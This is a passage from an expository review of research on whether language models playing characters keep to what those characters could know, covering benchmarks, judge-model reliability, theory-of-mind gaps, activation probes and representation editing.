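Much of this improvement comes from simply giving the model retrieved passages and example answers. With only these, GPT-3.5 reached 64% on known errors and 82% on unknown ones. The passages helped more with known errors because they contain the correct facts, while the examples helped more with unknown errors because they show a suitably confused reply.

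A more serious problem is that every question in RoleKE-Bench contains an error, so prompting a model to doubt the question is bound to look good. The same prompt might lead a model playing Newton to deny that he graduated in 1665, and these scores would not reveal it. TimeChara includes questions that the character should simply answer, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to see the drawbacks of Narrative-Experts.

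### How far can a judge model be trusted?

The best way to check a judge is to compare its scores with people's. CharacterBench allows this on a large scale because human annotators scored all of its 22,859 samples, which cover 3,956 characters and 11 aspects of role-play. One aspect is boundary consistency, with 1,472 samples. For these, the researchers picked a detail in a character's profile that sets a limit, such as a life in 17th-century England, and wrote a question to test it, such as whether the character is familiar with computers. The question comes at the end of a conversation that averages more than 12 turns, so the model has to apply the limit long after the profile was given. Two annotators scored each reply on a three-point scale, and a third joined them if they disagreed.

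General-purpose judges matched these human scores poorly. On the English boundary questions, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.35 with the annotators' scores. The correlation rose to 0.53 when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o which detail of the profile the question was testing. They also trained a judge, CharacterJudge, which reached 0.65, but this still leaves more than half of the variation in the human scores unexplained.

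CharacterJudge then graded 18 models from 2024 and earlier. On boundary consistency, the top scorers were Claude 3 Opus in English, with 4.45 out of 5, and Baichuan-NPC, a model made for role-play, in Chinese, with 4.24. Small differences between models in such a ranking mean little, because averaging over many replies evens out a judge's random errors but doesn't remove a bias toward a certain kind of reply.

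TimeChara's judge had an easier task because it made a yes-or-no decision and was given a note on what the character knew, and it agreed with human raters more closely. On 50 questions, it passed 33 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies to a plain prompt, while the raters passed an average of 31.5. With Narrative-Experts, the judge passed 42 and the raters 40. The judge was slightly more lenient, but both passed more replies with Narrative-Experts than with the plain prompt.

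Judge models may also be biased toward their own work. Zhang and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V2 as their judge because GPT-4o had written the questions, and DeepSeek-V2 agreed with human labels slightly more often than GPT-4o did. They take this as confirmation that GPT-4o was biased, though such a small difference could have other causes. Their choice also didn't remove the problem, because DeepSeek-V2 was one of the 21 models tested and therefore graded its own replies.

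Newer judges still score the same model differently. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus averaged 95.0 on one role-play benchmark when Claude 4.6 Sonnet judged, 87.6 with GPT-5.1 Chat and 84.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest score came from a judge in the same model family, which could reflect favoritism or more lenient scoring of every model. Either way, scores from different judges are not comparable.

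### Results for newer models

*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRBench, a benchmark drawn from 16 English and Chinese novels, and tests 12 models on it, including GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.7. These models are newer than those in the TimeChara, RoleKE-Bench and CharacterBench papers, though no longer the latest. The researchers ask a character about something outside its knowledge, such as a later plot event, and give the reply two scores from 1 to 10. The first is for not revealing the answer. The second is for responding suitably, by admitting uncertainty, refusing or making a reasonable guess instead of confidently inventing something.

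Models were generally better at not leaking knowledge than at responding well. With a plain prompt in English, Qwen3 8B scored 8.85 for not leaking and 6.63 for its response. The much smaller Qwen3 0.6B scored nearly as high for not leaking, at 8.46, but a model of that size has probably memorized little of these novels, which may explain part of its score. Both scores come only from questions outside the boundary, so neither measures over-refusal.

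Larger models kept to the boundary only slightly better. Averaged over both scores and both languages, Qwen3 0.6B scored 7.30 for boundary-keeping, Qwen3 8B scored 7.84 and the much larger Qwen3-Max scored 7.89. Their scores for coherent and natural replies differed more, at 5.93, 7.45 and 7.73. A prompt that organizes the character's memories and marks the period each belongs to raised Qwen3-Max's boundary score to 8.02. All these figures come from one run per model and a judge that Wang and colleagues adjusted to match a single human rater, so differences of a tenth of a point are not reliable.

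### Testing on famous characters

Most of these benchmarks use famous characters who already appear in the models' training data. A good score may therefore reflect what the model learned about Harry Potter in training rather than an ability to play a character from a description. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested this by replacing the character's name in the prompt with "anonymous character." They put the name back into the replies before scoring so that its absence would not affect the judge.

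The effect was modest. On CharacterEval, which scores replies from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for staying true to the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fell from 3.25 to 3.23, which could be chance, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, a judge comparing replies directly preferred those from the named versions more often. GPT-4o's largest drops were in how the character behaved and spoke. Its score for avoiding false knowledge fell only from 3.02 to 2.97, which was not statistically significant.

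These figures may understate how much fame helps, because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played. A profile of Harry still mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione. In one example, Professor McGonagall questions an unnamed Draco Malfoy about Potter and Longbottom, and any model that knows the novels could guess who he is. The researchers acknowledge that nicknames and well-known traits can also reveal a character's identity.

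Hiding the name would also make TimeChara's questions about the future too easy, because a model that cannot identify its character as Harry cannot reveal whom he marries. Researchers need famous names to test whether a model can withhold information from its training, and anonymous or newly invented characters to test whether it can work out a boundary from the profile alone.

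## Do models miss the boundary, or see it and cross it?

When GPT-3.5 played characters from novels for Ahn and colleagues, it usually identified that an event lay in the character's future, but often revealed the event anyway. Scoring only the final reply doesn't distinguish this failure from a misjudgment of what the character knows. Developers need to distinguish the two because giving the model better information about the character helps only if it misjudged the boundary.

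Two studies from autumn 2026 measure a model's judgment of what a character knows separately from its reply in character. Both find that most models can state the boundary and still cross it, but their results for the strongest models differ greatly.

### Awareness and compliance as separate scores

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, CHARM, from eight characters from each of five regions: the English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional, and half are historical and half contemporary. The models play the 20 historical characters, such as Confucius, Don Quixote and the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin. The contemporary characters, such as Steve Jobs and the Korean esports player Faker, serve as people the historical ones cannot know about.

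In the awareness test, the model answers yes-or-no questions about 30 modern things and about the contemporary characters from its own character's region. In a separate run, with no record of those answers, it faces 1,332 multiple-choice questions that take the same things and people for granted. The researchers then match the two results:

| | Refuses the multiple-choice question | Answers it |
|---|---|---|
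| Denies that the character knows of it | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Claims that the character knows of it | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

Both outcomes in the right-hand column count as character hallucination. In the results below, all figures are percentages:

| Model | Awareness | Recognition failure | Compliance gap | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 64.4 |
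| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 21.5 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 18.9 |

For every model, the compliance gap is larger than the rate of recognition failure. In about 92% of the cases where GPT-5.5 answered a question it should have refused, it correctly said in the other run that the character lacked the knowledge. For Gemma and Qwen3 the share was just over 60%, so these smaller models also misjudged the boundary fairly often.

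Neither test includes questions about things the character knows, so the scores can't show whether a model refuses too often. Qwen3 8B, for example, has the lowest awareness but the second-highest compliance, and it may simply refuse readily.

The separate runs also limit what "awareness" can mean here, because a model answering the second question does not have its own denial in context. To test how much this matters, the researchers put both questions to GPT-4o in the same conversation, and its compliance on questions about other characters rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They caution that GPT-4o may have refused only to stay consistent with the "no" it had just given. Either way, the result suggests that GPT-4o failed mostly because it did not use what it could have said about the character.

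### Did the answers reveal any knowledge?

A model can fail the compliance test without leaking anything. A model playing Shakespeare should refuse to name Beth Harmon's teacher. If it picks "the local chess club president", the answer is wrong and reveals no knowledge of the drama, but CHARM still counts it as a compliance gap.

To find the real leaks, Han and colleagues look for what they call parametric override, in which a model uses knowledge from its weights despite recognizing that the character lacks it. For questions about other characters, an override has to meet three conditions. For example, a model playing Shakespeare must deny knowing Beth Harmon, but still choose the correct answer, Mr. Shaibel the custodian, when asked who taught her. It must also choose Mr. Shaibel when it plays Beth Harmon herself, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

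| Model | Compliance gap, modern things | Compliance gap, other characters | True answers after a denial (of 732 questions) | Confirmed as overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% | 519 | 510 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% | 388 | 388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 60.9% | 243 | 212 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0% | 53.3% | 234 | 189 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2% | 30.1% | 101 | 51 |

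The overrides occurred on 6% of all 732 questions for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-5.5. So GPT-4o, which has the largest overall gap in the benchmark, revealed the fewest facts about other characters. The paper reports the overrides as a share of the true answers instead, which gives 78% and 98% and makes the two models look similar.

GPT-4o's gap of 78% on these questions amounts to about 571 cases, and it chose the true answer in only 60 of them. Picking at random among the four options other than the refusal would have produced about 143, so GPT-4o seems to have avoided the true answer. This may be because the prompt's instruction was to choose the answer that the character "would most likely provide." A wrong answer could be a reasonable prediction of what Shakespeare would say if forced to answer a question about a stranger's chess teacher. Choosing it is still poor role-play, since he has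 no reason to invent a fact about someone he has never heard of, but it isn't a failure to hold back knowledge.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did leak, but almost only on questions about other characters, and they nearly always refused questions about smartphones and other modern things. The researchers suggest that specific facts about a person are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The phrasing of the questions may also contribute. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" asks Shakespeare about his own habits. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like a quiz question, and the prompt asks for the character's likely answer but also tells the model to "select the correct answer." Testing quiz-style questions about smartphones would show how much of the difference comes from the phrasing.

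### Differences between regions

Averaged over the six models, the compliance gap was largest for characters from Spain (58.5%), followed by the English-speaking countries (50.2%), China (48.6%), Indonesia (39.7%) and South Korea (38.9%). Han and colleagues think this may reflect how much relevant text the models were trained on. A model trained on more text about Steve Jobs has more information to suppress when it plays Queen Victoria and is asked about him.

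The pattern is far from uniform. GPT-5.5 had its smallest gap with English-speaking characters, at 38.9%, and its largest with Spanish and Chinese ones. Qwen3 8B had a larger gap with Korean characters (30.7%) than with English-speaking ones (19.7%). Each region has only four roles, so one or two unusual characters could shift its average. The researchers call the differences broad tendencies. Comparing famous and obscure characters within a single region would test their explanation more directly.

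### When the secret is in the model's input

Zhang studies facts that the model reads in its input, as when the two mechanics discuss a mirror in Spanish. The input also contains information about what the character can hear and understand. The model replies in its own words.

A reply that mentions the right place could be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore writes every scene in two versions, or twins, that are identical except for the hidden fact. In one scene, the record marks a remark by Alex as inaudible to a volunteer called Mira Sen. Alex says that the glove is in the church in version A, and that the broom is in the stairwell in version B. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location.

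The score for one reply is

D = I(target) − I(foil),

where I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own version and 0 if it does not, and I(foil) is the same for the other version. The average of D, which Zhang calls net use, shows how often characters draw on the hidden fact once guesses have canceled out. For Mira, three ways of replying would score as follows:

| Mira's reply | D in version A | D in version B | Net use |
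|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hidden fact each time | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 points |
| Guesses "the church" each time | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 points |
| Says she heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 points |

Qwen3.5 9B replied in the first way. Playing Mira, it said in version A, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church," and in version B it named the broom and the stairwell. The model answered no both times when asked separately, outside the role, whether Mira had heard the remark.

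Most of the 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in the main experiment behaved like this. Net use averaged 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72.2 points for speech it can't hear, and no model scored below 45 on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, replies named the target in only 0.3% of cases. The leak also occurred without a leading question. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what had been said, and still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

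Misreading the scene explains little of this leakage. Ten of the 11 models each judged correctly in at least 87% of scenes whether the character could understand the foreign speech. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered every time that the character understood. Net use was 68.4 points in the scenes that models judged correctly, slightly higher than the average over all scenes. For unheard speech, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misjudged what the character could hear, so part of their leakage comes from misreading the scene.

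Unlike CHARM's questions, Zhang's scenes include controls in which the character can hear or understand the same speech and should pass it on.

Further scenes, with new characters in invented towns, covered actions the character could not see and private messages it could not read. Net use was 61 points for the actions and 72 for the messages. In four of the models, the hidden fact also changed what characters did, which in a detective game would lead a character straight to the evidence. When the character had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to point to the other place shifted the choice toward that place by 49 to 63 points.

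### Strong models and the layout of the prompt

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and the large open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on the question of what had been said. The 11 smaller open-weight models averaged 82 and 87 points on this question.

| Model | Net use, speech it cannot understand | Net use, speech it cannot hear | Permitted speech passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
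| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 94% |

Five of the six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points, and all six shared nearly everything their characters were allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more, and its leakage rose to 35.8 points when the record stated outright that the character had not understood the speech. DeepSeek's result shows that size alone does not solve the problem. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in the 9B model. Very small models may leak less only because they make poorer use of anything they read.

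Some models kept the boundary only in one layout. Gemma 4 31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first set of scenes but at no more than 4 in a later set with a simpler prompt. Zhang traced the difference by moving one feature at a time from the first prompt into the second. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's leakage from 0 to 62 points. For Qwen3.8 27B, the character description made the difference, raising leakage from 9 to 68 points. Both effects appeared again in 96 new scenes, where Gemma's leakage rose from 0 to 96 points.

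All these versions of the prompt still marked the speech as inaudible, and the models still passed on most speech that the character could hear. With all the features changed together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A developer who reorganizes the character sheet after testing a model may therefore have to retest the model.

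These scenes are short, follow templates and contain a single secret, and the proprietary models had only one run per condition. Their low scores are good evidence that a model can keep a clearly marked boundary, but they don't show how it would manage a long game with dozens of characters.

### Why the two studies disagree about strong models

GPT-5.5 leaked true facts about other characters on most of CHARM's questions, while GPT-6 Sol leaked almost nothing in Zhang's scenes. The two studies have no model in common, so some of the difference may be because GPT-6 Sol, the newer model, is better at keeping to what a character knows.

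The tasks also differ in ways that probably matter more. In Zhang's scenes, the input includes both the fact and a note that the character can't hear or understand it. In CHARM, a model playing Shakespeare gets a one-line profile that doesn't mention Beth Harmon, and has to infer that he can't know her. The fact about her chess teacher comes from the model's weights, where nothing marks it as something Shakespeare can't know. CHARM then offers the true answer as one of five options and asks for the correct one, whereas Zhang's characters can say anything. The scoring also differs, because a wrong guess counts as a violation in CHARM but cancels out in net use.

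CHARM's results count against the idea that strong models can hold back what they read in the prompt but not what they learned in training. GPT-5.5 learned about smartphones in training, yet it rarely answered questions about them when playing a historical character. It had trouble instead with quiz-like questions about named people. A cleaner comparison would test the same models on the same facts under both conditions. A model playing Shakespeare could be asked an open question about Beth Harmon, with and without the answer in the prompt. Each version could be run with and without a note that he has never heard of her.

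### The same gap in reasoning about other minds

Models show a similar gap when they read about a character instead of playing it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The last two questions require the model to apply theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want.

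GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 64.4% of those about behavior and 40.0% of those about whether the behavior was reasonable. Guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4o got 15.3% of the reasonableness questions right, so it usually blamed people like Mary for ignoring something they could not have known. o1-preview scored highest on behavior, with 84.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on reasonableness, with 65.8%.

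A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behavior from 67.0% to 68.9%. But when Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about Mary's awareness back into the prompt, the score rose to 96.9%. The model could work out what the person knew, and it used that conclusion once it was in the prompt. This resembles what happened when GPT-4o answered both CHARM questions in one conversation.

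Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ask whether models lack the ability to apply such a conclusion or have the ability but don't use it. On the same stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behavior, and a reminder raised its behavior score to 63.2%. This partly supports the second explanation, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong. Showing the model a solved example raised its behavior score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The study covers only three fairly small models. Its starting figures also differ from the 88.1% and 38.5% that Gu and colleagues measured for the same Llama model, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask the questions and extract the answers.

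Newer models still have this difficulty in longer stories. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a man who throws a stick for his dog in a park. The narrator mentions that the dog has found someone bleeding in the bushes, which the man cannot see. When asked what he will do next, many models answer that he will call an ambulance, but the correct answer is that he will look for his dog. Claude 4.5 Opus chose correctly in 69% of such stories and GPT-5.4 in 61%, compared with 92% for two human readers and 50% for guessing. Telling models to attend to what the character knows raised scores by 14.8 points on average. Scores were about the same when models wrote their own predictions, so the multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain the gap.

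### Does thinking first help?

Letting models write out their reasoning before they reply, which should give them a chance to notice the boundary, helped only in some cases. In Zhang's scenes, it changed net use of speech the character couldn't understand by less than a point on average across seven open-weight models. For unheard speech, average net use fell by 8.5 points, nearly all of it because Qwen3.8 27B dropped from 73 to 18. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also improved with more reasoning, from 26 points to 3 for speech in an unknown language. In the stories about the park and similar scenes, more reasoning brought no clear gain.

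Step-by-step reasoning can overlook what a character doesn't know. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a neighbor sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbor will do, GPT-4o noted the snake, considered the neighbor's safety and concluded that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbor knew about the snake.

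Models also sometimes notice the boundary and cross it anyway. In one of Zhang's scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, and then had the character report where the wallet was. Another model's character said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Forgetting to consider the character's knowledge therefore explains many of these failures, but not all.

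### Why would a model cross a boundary it can state?

Zhang suggests that the cause may be how people write fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. A model trained on such text has had a lot of practice continuing scenes from an omniscient point of view. It answers correctly when asked about the boundary but falls back on that point of view when it writes dialogue.

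If this is right, a model should leak about as much whether it plays the character or writes the character's line as the scene's author. Zhang tested this on the open-weight models. When they wrote as authors, net use was 76 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 81 for speech it couldn't hear, each 6 points lower than in role-play. Telling the models in the role-play prompt that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it stayed above 60.

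The result fits the explanation, but it would fit others too. Authors and role-players received the same record and wrote the same kind of line, so anything that makes models use whatever is in front of them would affect both. Good fiction also keeps characters from acting on what only the reader knows. A novelist who tells the reader that a glass is poisoned usually lets the victim drink from it, because the suspense depends on the victim not knowing. A model that had fully learned this convention would let the narrator reveal the secret while keeping the character unaware of it. At most, then, the models have learned to write with the whole scene in view, but not to keep track of who knows what.

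Similar failures occur outside stories. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios, although its internal activations distinguished appropriate from inappropriate sharing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them not to hint at it, but the word still influenced the themes of the models' stories. If models generally have difficulty ignoring information in their input, that would explain these results and Zhang's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, suggests that models may instead apply what they know about other minds only when a question looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This would explain why models answer correctly when asked directly what Mira heard but not when asked casually about the glove.

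Moving the same secrets out of fiction could test the fiction explanation. For example, a model could answer emails for an employee who was left off a confidential thread. Its input would include the thread and a note that the employee has not seen it. If the model leaked as much as it does in Zhang's scenes, the habits of novelists would be a less likely cause.

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, the first on dialogues in which one all-knowing model wrote both speakers, and the second on dialogues between two separate models that each saw only their own speaker's goals and secrets. Researchers could then run both copies on Zhang's twin scenes. If writing from an all-seeing position causes the leak, the first copy should leak more. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of dialogue in *Is this the real life?* and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the all-knowing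 scripts. It became only slightly better at playing one speaker without access to the other's mind, but they measured how well speakers reached their goals and how natural they sounded, not how often secrets leaked.

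## What happens inside the model?

In the experiments so far, researchers judged models by their replies. When the model playing Marie Curie claimed not to know the 46th president and then named him, the reply showed that the model had the name available, but not whether anything inside the model marked the name as beyond her knowledge. Some researchers have looked for such a mark in activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text.

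### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into words and parts of words, called tokens, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. In a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B, the list contains 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what the list means by looking at it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from it.

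Suppose researchers want to find out whether the activations distinguish dead people from living ones. They give the model the prompt "You are Albert Einstein," record the activations at the last token and label them "dead." They do the same for Taylor Swift, with the label "alive," and for many other people. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the list and gives each person the score

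s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "dead" and a negative score means "alive." The researchers test the probe on people who were not in the training set. With equal numbers of dead and living people, guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy near 100% means that a weighted sum is enough to separate the two groups.

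The weights also define the direction in which changing the activations raises the score fastest, so researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "rejection direction" in a model.

### Playing someone who has died

*Concept Incongruence* combines probes with a test of how models role-play people who have died. The researchers had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each figure to name presidents of the United States by number, such as the 41st, and by year, from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after it. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly. When playing a figure, they were supposed to answer correctly up to the figure's death and abstain after it, by refusing or by saying that the figure could not know.

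Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7% of the questions about the time after the figure's death, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6%, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano on less than 3%. These rates overstate how often the models withheld the answer, because about 60% of Llama's abstentions still named a president, as Curie's reply did. According to the answer rates on the *Concept Incongruence* project page, Llama withheld the name on about 6% of the questions and Claude on about 7%, so Llama was no better than Claude at withholding it.

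Abstention rates also didn't jump at the character's year of death. Claude's rose gradually as the questions moved past that year, and Llama's changed less. The researchers conclude that the models have no clear boundary, since a model with a clear but misplaced one would switch sharply at the wrong date. But their curves average over all the characters. If a model switched sharply for each character, but five years late for one and twelve years late for another, the average would still rise gradually. Separate curves for each character would show whether the switches are sharp or gradual.

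To abstain at the right point, a model has to identify when the event happened, recall when the character died and compare the two dates. The researchers trained probes to distinguish dead people from living ones, using 1,000 of each and keeping a fifth of them for testing. The probe for Llama reached about 85% accuracy when the prompt was "You are" followed by the name, and nearly 100% when it was "Tell me something about" followed by the name. The researchers take this as evidence that Llama doesn't reliably encode death when it plays someone.

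However, the two prompts differ in more than the role. The second asks for facts about the person, which could make biographical information easier to read from the activations. Being alive is also part of most roles, so a model playing Einstein has good reason to say that he is alive. When the researchers asked Llama "Are you dead or alive?" in role, they scored 88.9% of its replies as correct, compared with 100% when they asked about the person from outside the role.

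The 85% also doesn't explain most of the failure. A probe could usually detect from Llama's activations that the character was dead, but Llama abstained on fewer than one in five of the questions where this mattered. Either the model didn't use the information or it never compared the date of death with the date in the question.

Further probes tested whether the model encodes the date of death precisely. The prompts placed a person in a particular year, and the probes predicted whether that person was dead by then. Their predictions were less accurate the closer the year was to the death, both in and out of role. When asked directly for the year of death, Llama was right 84% of the time in role and 91% out of role. Uncertainty about the exact year could explain mistakes about a president who took office shortly after the character died, but it is a poor explanation for naming one who took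 office 30 years later.

### A shifted sense of time

Role-play also made the models less accurate about the presidents they did name. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, but barely fell for Claude. It also fell when models played living people such as Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, so the characters' deaths can't fully explain the drop.

The researchers suspected that playing a role distorts how a model represents time. They trained a probe to predict a year from the model's activations, using questions about a particular year of a president's term. The probe's typical error rose from 2.6 years out of role to 10.8 years in role for Llama, and from 2.2 to 5.4 for Gemma. The order of events stayed almost the same, which suggests that role-play shifts the model's dates without scrambling them.

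A second test fits this explanation less well. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a given year. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6% when it played a role, but the error of a probe for release dates rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, which seems far too little to explain the drop. An accuracy of 38.6% is also worse than chance, so something must have pushed Llama toward wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been good role-play, since Humphrey Bogart, who died in 1957, might well say no when asked whether a film came out in 1980. Gemma also lost more than 10 points on a test of common sense when it played a role, so the decline isn't limited to dates.

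Telling the models exactly what to check helped a great deal with abstention. The researchers wrote a stricter prompt that gave the character's year of death and instructed the model to compare it with the year of the event:

| Model | Abstention after death, plain prompt | Abstention after death, strict prompt | Accuracy of answers, plain prompt | Accuracy of answers, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
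| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 68.0% | 91.8% | 83.9% |

Abstention rose by 88 points for Claude and 87 for GPT-4.1 nano, while their accuracy fell by about 7 and 14 points. Replies in which a model abstained and then answered anyway also became rare. The strict prompt includes the date that a model may misremember and an instruction to make the comparison, so the large gain suggests that the models could apply the boundary once it was stated explicitly.

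The researchers think accuracy fell because the strict prompt immersed the models more deeply in their roles and further distorted their representation of time. The probe for release dates became less accurate, with its error on Llama rising to 8.2 years. But the researchers didn't change the activations to test whether this would restore the correct answers, so the distortion could be a side effect of the prompt rather than the cause of the errors.

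### Why Gandalf refuses some questions and answers others

Liu and colleagues looked inside models to explain why they refuse some questions beyond a character's knowledge much more reliably than others. Their benchmark, RoleRef, expands TimeChara and has four types of question that conflict with the role, plus ordinary questions that the character should answer. The table gives an example of each for Gandalf, with the scores of the best model they tested and of a small one:

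| Type of question | Example for Gandalf | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | How did he feel when he first saw Frodo? | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| Another fictional universe | Why did Aunt Petunia dye Dudley's old clothes gray for Harry Potter? | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts the character sheet | How can someone become as omnipotent as he is? (The sheet says he isn't.) | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| False fact about the story | How did he use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? | 1.49 | 1.08 |
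| Event the character missed | Was he there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo? | 1.38 | 0.88 |

A GPT-4o judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. Each score averages several qualities, including style, factual accuracy and refusal, so it is not a refusal rate. Even so, both models did almost perfectly on the kind of conflict in the Aunt Petunia question and much worse on questions about events that Gandalf missed.

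Liu and colleagues call the conflicts with another universe and with the character sheet "contextual," and the other two "parametric." They argue that models are good at spotting conflicts with the prompt but poor at spotting conflicts with what they learned in training. The labels are a little misleading, because Aunt Petunia isn't in the prompt either; the model learned about both her and Goldberry in training.

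The questions differ in how much the model must work out. Petunia and Dudley clearly don't belong in *The Lord of the Rings*, so a model can refuse without recalling anything about the clothes. To handle the question about Goldberry and Frodo, who are both in the book, it has to remember who was present at their farewell. The prompt also told models to refuse anything beyond the character's knowledge. That may help explain why they did well on questions about other universes here, whereas GPT-5.5 often named Beth Harmon's chess teacher in Han and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

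Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it should refuse a question. The probes were more accurate on contextual conflicts than on parametric ones, and the researchers conclude that models lack awareness of parametric conflicts. The training data weakens this conclusion. It consisted of 200 ordinary questions, 200 about other universes and 200 with false facts about the story. None concerned events the character had missed, although the researchers included questions about such events in the score for parametric conflicts. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred only because the probes weren't trained on that kind of question.

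The researchers also mapped the activations in Llama 3.1 8B's last layer using t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat picture. Questions about other universes formed groups apart from the ordinary questions, in what the researchers call a "rejection region." Most questions about false facts and missed events overlapped with the ordinary ones, in a "direct response region." In one example, a model playing Gandalf agreed that he had recommended the Prancing Pony inn to Frodo, though in the novel Tom Bombadil did. The researchers think this question probably fell in the direct response region.

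A question's position in the map's rejection region doesn't establish that the model recognizes a conflict. The map also groups questions by character and by series of novels, so a question about Aunt Petunia may sit apart from Gandalf's other questions just because its subject is different. Groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the full activations. A better test is to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

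### Editing the activations

Liu and colleagues did this with representation editing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each character, they started with a batch of ordinary questions and a batch of questions the model already reliably refused because they belonged to other characters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question.

They then subtract the activations for ordinary questions from those for conflicting ones, average the differences, and set to zero any numbers that vary greatly from one pair of questions to the next. The resulting list, called the rejection direction, d, is meant to capture what changes inside the model when it refuses. For example, if each list had only three numbers and two pairs gave the differences (2, 1, 6) and (2, 1, −4), the average would be (2, 1, 1). The last number is inconsistent between the pairs, so d would be (2,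 1, 0).

When a new question arrives, the method measures how similar its activations h are to d. If the similarity exceeds a threshold τ, the method adds a multiple of d to them:

h′ = h + αd if sim(h, d) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise.

The number α sets how strongly the edit pushes the model toward refusal. The threshold is meant to protect ordinary questions, most of which should fall below it.

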